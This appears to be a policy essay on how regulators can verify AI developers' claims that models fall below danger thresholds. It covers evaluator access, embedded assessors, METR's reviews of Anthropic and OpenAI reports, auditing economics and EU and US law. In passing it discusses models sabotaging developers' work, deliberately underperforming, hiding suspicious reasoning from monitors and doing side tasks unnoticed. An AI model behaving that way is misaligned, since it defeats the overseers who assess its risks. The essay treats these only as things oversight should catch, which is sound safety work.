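Assurance levels describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a separate scale for what evaluators receive. It combines access to the model, information about the model, and time:

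| Access level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Can query the model and read its answers, with minimal information about it | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Can also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, with substantial information | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, including fine-tuning, with comprehensive information | Very large jumps in ability, or when a decision to release depends on the result |

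The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. The three levels of access are an attempt to define it. Charnock and colleagues match them to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

A below-threshold result often decides whether a developer can release a model without stronger safeguards, so many claims of such a result would need AL3 on this scale. One reason is that an evaluator at AL1 can't fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities.

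In practice, evaluators have often had much less access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators can run a prepared test in that time, but they can't do much to fix a bad harness or follow up on a strange result.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators now work at a developer's offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The second such assessment took place at OpenAI's offices, where METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack.

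Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the developer give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. Under their proposal, evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information, but evaluators would keep editorial control and would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the board, and eventually to a government body.

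The paper focuses on the risks of AI that developers use internally, not on dangerous-capability scores. But the same access could help a regulator judge a developer's claim that a model falls below a capability threshold. An evaluator inside the company could ask which runs the team discarded, read the transcripts of failed attempts, and find out whether any staff disagreed with the conclusion.

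In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" soon afterwards. The two companies have since set up quite different arrangements.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also say what Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified. Charnock and colleagues recommended a similar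 arrangement.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but receive less information than METR. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic can therefore block a SecureBio report on biological misuse, which is one of the most common subjects of claims that a model is below a danger threshold.

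OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Each has a narrower task:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
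| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These tasks are relevant to a claim that a model is below a capability threshold mostly because they show whether a model might hide its abilities and whether OpenAI would notice. None of them tests whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

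Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which is valuable because readers can then learn of the refusal.

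Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve individual members of an assessment team. thezvi welcomes the four assessments but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

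OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Boise State Public Radio also reports OpenAI's statement that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company describes the agreements as a first phase. Limited access is understandable at that stage, but the current terms don't give assessors employee-like access, because an employee can usually talk to a colleague without the company's approval.

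### A randomised trial of auditors

Researchers have run an experiment on how independence affects pollution auditors' reports, but not one on AI evaluators. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors. The auditors measured the factories' emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

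The system already had safeguards. An audit firm could work for a factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

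1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system so the researchers could compare the honesty of the two groups.

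Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not just from better auditors.

The old reports were almost useless as evidence. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors must have given clean reports to at least 88% of the factories that broke the limit. In the terms used for developers' reports, the likelihood ratio was at most about 1.1, so a clean report could have lowered a regulator's estimate that a factory was breaking the limit only from 59% to about 56%.

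The auditors also reported that nearly three-quarters of the factories were just below the particulate limit, when only 19% were. A regulator could look for similar bunching in AI developers' claims that their models fall below a threshold, but it would need far more claims than developers produce today.

More honest reports also led factories to pollute less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest factories discharged less water pollution. Those factories had the most to fear, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the average fall depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard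 deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015.

### What carries over to AI

The trial is strong evidence that auditors skew their reports when their clients choose and pay them, and that a regulator can change this. It's weaker evidence about which reform to copy, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade after the two years they studied, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

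AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in several ways that matter:

- An engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. An evaluator who repeats a developer's test may get the same wrong answer if the test is bad or the elicitation weak.
- Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, so random assignment was easy. Only a few groups can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons.
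- Factories had to submit an audit by law, and the regulator could punish them. Most AI evaluators are guests.
- The old Gujarat system was openly poor. AI evaluators who take no fees and care about their reputations may already be more honest, which leaves less room for improvement.

Central payment is probably the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge every large developer a levy and pay evaluators a fixed fee covering the full cost of the work. Ten AAL-2 audits a year would cost at least $10 million, based on the January estimate. Donations also remove the need for developers to pay evaluators, and METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in six months. But donations leave the regulator dependent on donors' priorities, whereas a levy would last as long as the law did.

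Random assignment would need a compromise. The regulator could keep a short list of qualified evaluators for each danger and choose from it, rather than letting the developer choose. If only one group qualifies, the regulator can still set the terms in advance so the developer can't bargain over them.

Re-checking is also practical. The 20% rate suited a system with thousands of readings, but an AI regulator will receive only a few important claims each year, so it could re-check part of every one. Simply repeating a test is a weak check, so the second evaluator should use its own harness and write some of its own questions.

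### Objections and replies

There is a shortage of experts to do this work. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Rules that keep evaluators from moving straight to or from AI companies would shrink the pool further. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead auditor could bring in specialists, so that no single organisation needs every skill. A regulator can also reserve experts for the difficult judgements. Counting refusals or comparing a reported score with the logs takes much less expertise than deciding whether a protein-design test is a valid proxy for weapon-making.

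Developers worry that evaluators will leak secrets or become a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers can reduce the risk with temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Evaluators who work in the developer's offices, on its machines, have less need to take anything away. But they may come across more secrets by accident, so security is a reason to control how evaluators work rather than to keep them out.

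Outside checks can also delay a release, which costs the developer money and may help a less careful competitor. Much of the delay comes from negotiating access and preparing tests, and both can happen before the final model exists. Standard contracts and a developer employee assigned to work with evaluators would help. Embedded evaluators can start during training. Some delay will remain, because an evaluator who finds something unexpected needs time to follow it up.

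It is harder to fix evaluators' dependence on developers for access. A developer that dislikes a report can offer less time or fewer model versions next year without giving a reason. Evaluators know this, and a contract covering a single evaluation can't remove the worry. A voluntary scheme can limit the problem by publishing every refusal of access and the reason for it, but solving it fully requires a legal right of entry. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom bank regulators place permanently inside large banks, but a bank can't end its inspectors' access.

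Access by itself isn't evidence, as sceptics point out. An evaluator with a company laptop may look in the wrong place, misunderstand what they find, or never run a test. A regulator should therefore lower its estimate of danger on the basis of a report of which tests the evaluators ran, what they asked to see and what they failed to find, not just because a developer let them in. Access does make a failure to find danger more informative, because an evaluator who could have seen the discarded runs was more likely to catch a developer that hid them.

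A regulator could measure how often evaluators catch problems by giving them a positive control, like the one developers can run on their own testing teams. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could have a developer plant hidden abilities or altered transcripts without telling the evaluators. The share the evaluators found would replace the guessed catch rate, at least for problems like the planted ones.

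## What outside checks of developers' claims have found

In the worked example, a dangerous model had a 35% chance of getting a favourable report, but the numbers behind that figure were guesses. A regulator could replace them with real ones if it knew what outside checks of developers' claims had found, but there is little public record of such checks. METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026 and agreed with the main conclusion each time, but in the latest review it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

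### A true conclusion with weak evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It argued that the automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, and that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, so the second point depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

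METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey, whose crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. Eleven employees chose the lowest option, "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

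Anthropic followed up with those five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said this. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic may have been right about what the employee meant, but an accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer the question.

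METR had more serious objections to the survey itself:

- The lowest option covered everything from 0% to 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic could have reported exactly the same result.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-ups could only make the model look less capable. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.
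- The question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.
- People are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as METR had found in an earlier trial with software developers.

METR also thought the argument had a gap. If a model ran all the experiments while humans chose the research direction, AI progress could speed up dramatically even though the model hadn't fully replaced any researchers.

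METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but probably would not have done so on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research.

This evidence came too late for a decision about release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR published its review on May 8. A regulator deciding in February would have had the survey but not the evidence from months of uneventful public use. The regulator should have found the claim unsupported, even though it was probably true.

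A regulator compiling a record of self-reports should therefore note separately whether each conclusion was true and whether the evidence supported it. If it counted only false conclusions, it would record Anthropic's report as a success. But the same survey might have produced the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model, so the regulator shouldn't give much weight to the next report that uses such a survey.

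The record should also be based on the original version of each report. METR's updated review drops the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording. Someone who read only the updated review would learn that METR had no significant objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence.

### What reviewers had to take on trust

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns a different danger, that a model might sabotage its developer's work or otherwise cause serious harm on its own initiative. Anthropic argued, and METR agreed, that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, partly because the models were unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.

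METR began by sending Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Several of them would be relevant to any below-threshold claim:

- Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the relevant abilities.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training.
- METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best Anthropic had seen internally.

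METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers. It tried to check them by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished the review. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview, which isn't much reassurance. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong and would say so, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 20% chance of exposing the error, while ten would have an 89% chance. Anthropic also found the candidates by asking for volunteers, who may not be typical of its staff.

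Anthropic told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep suspicious content out of its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting problems. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake came from miscommunication within the company.

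The question worked because Anthropic was willing to look for its own mistake. METR said it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. For example, it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into the newer models. METR's agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic hadn't made an obvious error, but much weaker evidence that it hadn't hidden something.

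Reviewers can also repeat a developer's mistakes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, examined a claim about Opus 4.6 that drew on the same staff survey. METR objected that "0 of 16" overstated the result, because five people had first given other answers. But it then wrongly wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. METR discovered the missing answer only in the later review, after Anthropic gave it more details about the follow-ups.

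In the March review, METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and dropped three objections because of answers Anthropic gave privately that didn't appear in its report. In one case, Anthropic had withheld a test result because it thought the test hadn't drawn out what the model could do. It told METR privately that the score was low, and METR was satisfied. The public has to trust METR's judgement on such points.

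Anthropic also volunteered that it had found flaws in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The flaws probably raised Opus 4.6's score, making the model look more dangerous than it was. METR still became slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments, which seems right, since the next mistake might make a model look safer than it is.

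### A claim with a private threshold

OpenAI's claims about gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025, are closer to an ordinary below-threshold claim. OpenAI reported that the model didn't reach the indicative thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It then fine-tuned the model for biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and concluded that the model still fell short of High.

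This fine-tuning took a lot of resources, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days.

METR was particularly concerned about ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't beaten the expert baseline, so a below-threshold claim could depend heavily on it. At METR's request, OpenAI ran extra checks on the test and trained the model on more similar material. OpenAI also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and re-ran every model.

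METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore assess whether the experiments were well designed, but not whether the results were below the thresholds.

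The review probably made the claim more reliable, because all four of METR's urgent requests about elicitation led to changes or new information. But a regulator shouldn't record the review as a successful check of OpenAI's conclusion, because METR didn't test the model independently or see the thresholds.

### When the incentive was to report a high score

Developers also have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, an expert mathematics benchmark on which no other model had solved more than about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 and found that it scored about 10%.

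OpenAI's and Epoch's results for o3 differed by 15 percentage points, which is too much for sampling error to explain. OpenAI probably used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the difference is about four standard errors. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or the different set of problems. The model had also changed. OpenAI had tuned the public version for everyday use and speed, and the ARC Prize Foundation said the released model was smaller than the one it had tested on another benchmark in December.

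OpenAI may have reported its 25% score accurately. Its December chart also showed a lower score, from a less generous setup, that was close to Epoch's result. But most people remembered the 25%, and customers couldn't buy the model and setup that had produced it.

If FrontierMath had been a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 20%, the two results would have been on opposite sides of it. A developer that wanted to claim its model was below the threshold would have had a reason to publish the 10% score. Both scores could be accurate, so a regulator would need to know which model and setup produced each one before accusing anyone of misreporting.

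### What happens after an adverse finding

Researchers have studied how companies respond to outside evaluators' findings about AI models. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

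Casper and colleagues classified 211 of these as adverse. To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. They judged 179 findings to be significant risks, using criteria set in advance. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

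They count a company as having responded only if it made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company must also have documented the change publicly and explicitly connected it to the outside finding. For example, a fix like the one OpenAI made to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's warning would count only if OpenAI itself published it and credited SecureBio.

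The study's main limitation is that it can't detect unpublished responses. Companies documented a response to 25 of the 179 findings, so the true share with a proportionate response could be from 14% to 100%. A company that documented no response may have ignored the finding. It may also have fixed the problem without publishing the fix, either to avoid drawing attention to a weakness in its safeguards or because it made many changes at once and didn't record what prompted each one.

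The Belfer Center study therefore gives a regulator good reason to ask companies what they did, but it doesn't measure how often self-reports are wrong. An outside finding can be worrying without contradicting anything the developer said, and evaluators tend to look where they expect problems, so the share of findings that were adverse (211 of 1,120, or 19%) is not the rate at which developers' claims fail.

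### Why these cases don't give an error rate

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews, but three agreements are very weak evidence of how often such conclusions are false. Finding no failures in three independent checks is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%, by the method used earlier for a model that fails every task. These checks weren't independent, since they involved one developer and one reviewer, and two of them examined the same survey.

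Developers also have a lot of control over which claims get a detailed review. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It labels 12 of them partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement, so METR couldn't have examined their private evidence in the same way.

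A developer can also leave a claim unreviewed. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that nobody requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, had the authority to ask for one.

This selection could make self-reports look better or worse than they are, though nobody has measured either effect. Suppose half of all claims come from careful developers, who are wrong 5% of the time, and half from careless ones, who are wrong 25% of the time. The true error rate is 15%, but if only careful developers invite reviewers, the recorded rate will be 5%. If reviewers instead concentrate on the most doubtful claims, the recorded rate will be too high.

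Some checks also leave little public record. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that model reports often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Charnock and colleagues note that some agreements have an exit clause, so if a review is adverse, the public may learn only that it took place. They also note that METR's Frontier Risk Report, which drew on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

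The cases are useful mainly for showing how self-reports go wrong. METR found small misstatements in Anthropic's work, but none that hid a dangerous model. The 5% chance of misstatement in the worked example refers to misstatements that do hide one. METR's most serious objection was to the survey, which would have been weak evidence even if Anthropic had reported every answer accurately. A regulator that spent its whole budget on re-checking numbers would have missed this weakness.

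### What a usable error rate would need

To estimate an error rate, a regulator first needs a complete list of below-threshold claims, including those that attracted no attention. It should then choose at random which ones to check. It can check doubtful claims more often if it adjusts the estimate afterwards. For example, if it checks half of the claims that fall close to a threshold and a tenth of the rest, each checked claim from the rest should count five times as much as each checked claim close to the threshold.

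The regulator also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure, and it should count false numbers, uninformative numbers and wrong conclusions separately. It can find many false numbers by comparing reports with logs. To find wrong conclusions, it needs a better test than the developer's, with a larger budget, a stronger harness and fine-tuning. It might also test the model again a year later, when elicitation has improved. Both tests could still miss a dangerous model, so the measured rate of wrong conclusions would be a minimum.

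Evaluators would have to report every check, including those that found nothing or ended early. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that these organisations share anonymous, combined findings about recurring failures, measurement tools and evaluators' performance. Their oversight body would receive the full reports, so it could also calculate separate rates for different developers, which outsiders couldn't do with the anonymous data.

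The biggest obstacle is the number of claims. The table shows how little a regulator can conclude from a small random sample, even if it finds no failures at all:

| Claims checked without finding a failure | Highest failure rate that fits the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If some claims fail, the estimate is still imprecise. Suppose a regulator checks 60 favourable reports at random and finds that five of the models are dangerous. That is 8.3%, almost the same as the 8.4% in the worked example, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 18%. The regulator in that example approves a model only if the probability of danger is below 5%, so even 60 thorough checks wouldn't settle whether it should approve. And with only a few important claims a year, collecting 60 would take so long that the early ones would concern obsolete models and tests.

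A regulator could estimate how often developers' reports contain misstatements much sooner by sampling individual statements instead of whole claims. A long model report contains dozens of scores and factual statements, so the regulator could choose 60 at random from a single year's reports, compare them with the developers' records, and calculate the share that were wrong. It would still need tests with planted abilities to estimate how often weak elicitation hides a danger, because the records show only what the model did under the elicitation the developer used.

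## What misreporting costs and what a regulator can demand

A developer that reports a false score may face a fine, a lawsuit, a public scandal or no consequences. If it would face no consequences, it can issue a reassuring report whatever its model can do, so a regulator should give that report very little weight. Penalties can make such reports more believable, but only if they are large compared with what the developer gains from a favourable result.

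### Why a costless statement carries little information

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much people can learn from someone who knows more than they do, wants something different, and faces no penalty for lying. To apply their model to AI safeguards, suppose an AI system warrants safeguards of some strictness between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. Only the developer knows the right level. The regulator wants to impose that level, and the developer wants safeguards 0.1 weaker. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level imposed and the level it wants.

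If the regulator believed exact reports, the developer would understate the right level by 0.1. The regulator would expect this and add 0.1 back, so the developer would understate by more, and so on. The regulator can therefore trust only vague reports. In the most informative arrangement, the developer reports "low" if the right level is below 0.7 and "high" if it is above. The regulator then imposes the average for the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose model warrants exactly 0.7 would like 0.6, which is equally far from both levels, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers on either side of 0.7 prefer the honest report.

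The regulator learns something from a report of "low", but "low" covers 70% of the range. If the developer wants safeguards at least 0.25 weaker than the regulator does, and misreporting carries no penalty, no report is informative.

A developer's claim that its model is below a dangerous-capability threshold can be uninformative. A developer that wants to avoid stronger safeguards whatever its model can do, and has nothing to fear from lying, will make that claim whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the claim gives the regulator no evidence about the model. Real developers do have something to fear, since employees may talk and outside evaluators may contradict them. The law can add to these deterrents.

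### What a penalty has to exceed

The basic condition for deterrence, which economists usually trace to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, is:

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting*

With a 50% chance of detection, a $1 million penalty deters a developer only if it would gain less than $500,000. A fine of 3% of turnover on a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, which deters gains of up to $300 million. The table applies the condition to the maximum penalties in the laws discussed below:

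| Maximum penalty | Largest gain it deters with 10% detection | With 50% detection | With certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, and a first violation in New York or Illinois) | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $3 million (a repeat violation in New York or Illinois) | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $180 million (the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, for one violation lasting 180 days) | $18 million | $90 million | $180 million |
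| $600 million (EU, for a turnover of $20 billion) | $60 million | $300 million | $600 million |

The gain from misreporting could easily exceed the American state penalties. A company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in about $1.7 billion a month. If an honest report would delay its next model by a month and cost it 5% of that month's revenue, the company would gain about $83 million by lying. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above 14%.

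"Detection" here includes proving the case and collecting the full penalty. If officials discover half of all false reports, win half of those cases, and collect half the maximum penalty on average, a $1 million maximum deters false reporting only as much as a certain penalty of $125,000 would.

If a court finds that a company lied about biological weapons, the company could lose customers and staff as well as having to pay a fine, and those losses might matter more than the fine. But this depends on the public finding out about the case, and a company may be able to settle without admitting anything.

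### Which reports to check, and when to be lenient

A regulator doesn't have the resources to check everything thoroughly. In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend studied a similar problem, in which an investor can find out how well a borrower's business did only by paying for an inspection. The best contract he found sets a fixed repayment, and the investor inspects only if the borrower claims that the business did too badly to repay in full.

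A borrower has no reason to falsely claim that it can't repay if an inspection always follows. By the same logic, an AI regulator should concentrate its checks on claims that a model falls below a danger threshold, because those claims let the developer avoid stronger safeguards. The regulator has little need to verify a developer's admission that its model is dangerous.

Random checks can also deter lying if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a check catches 80% of false reports, the penalty is $600 million and a developer gains $83 million by lying. The regulator then has to check only about 17% of below-threshold claims to make lying unprofitable. With a $1 million penalty, no amount of checking is enough. But a regulator would still want to check more than 17%, because the threat of a fine doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

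Developers sometimes discover their own mistakes, as OpenAI did when it corrected GPT-6 Astra's health benchmark results after 19 days. A regulator wants to hear about such mistakes quickly. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that it can reward people for reporting their own violations without weakening deterrence much. If the penalty is $600 million and the chance of detection is 50%, a developer that has misreported expects to pay $300 million, so it will confess if the penalty for doing so is $290 million. The expected cost of misreporting hardly changes, and the regulator no longer has to find the violation itself.

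The discount for confessing a deliberate lie shouldn't be much larger than this. If confession carried no penalty, a developer could misreport its results, release its model, earn money for six months and then confess. The offer should also end once an investigation starts, or developers will wait to see whether they are caught. But I think a regulator could safely waive the penalty for an honest mistake that the developer corrects promptly.

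### Four questions about each law

How much a regulator can rely on a report depends on whether the developer had to make it, whether officials can test the model themselves, what a false statement costs, and whether an honest but weak test breaks the law. The position in early December 2026 is roughly as follows:

| Law or agreement | Must the developer report the result? | Can the regulator test the model? | Maximum penalty | Is an honest but weak test a breach? |
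|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, in detail to the AI Office if it follows the Code | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It can be |
| California SB 53 | Yes, in a public summary | No | $1 million per violation | Usually not |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, in a public summary | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Usually not |
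| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Yes, in a public summary | No, but an auditor checks compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Usually not |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, in a public report | Licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day | It could be |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No legal duty | No | None | No |

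### The European Union

The AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers of any regulator in the table. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules from August 2, 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

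Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, to investigate a serious risk or to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle it. It can fine a developer that refuses access, or that intentionally or negligently answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the Commission asked for every result on a test and a developer sent only the lowest of five scores, the developer would be liable for giving incomplete information, even though that score was accurate.

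CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but that regulators presume a company that follows it is complying with the Act. Companies that don't follow the Code have to show compliance another way. Meta had said it wouldn't sign.

Companies that sign the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They can redact it only where national security laws require. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The full report must contain all relevant evaluation results, the elicitation methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

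Five sample transcripts provide little protection against fraud. If a developer had altered 5% of its transcripts, a random sample of five would include an altered one only 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and a sample of 60 would raise the chance to 95%. The Office should also select the transcripts itself, because the Code leaves the sampling to the developer.

The public sees much less of this. Signatories have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, which CSET criticises because it reduces outside scrutiny.

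The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless one of two exemptions applies. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create a materially different route to harm, and it must score no higher than the reference model on "light-weight" benchmarks, except for minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

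The weakness of this exemption is that the developer runs the benchmarks, so its own low score can excuse it from the outside test that might have shown the score was too low. Newer models make better use of large token budgets in cyber tests, so a quick benchmark with a small budget could give an older and a newer model the same score, even if the newer one would be far more capable for an attacker who used a large budget.

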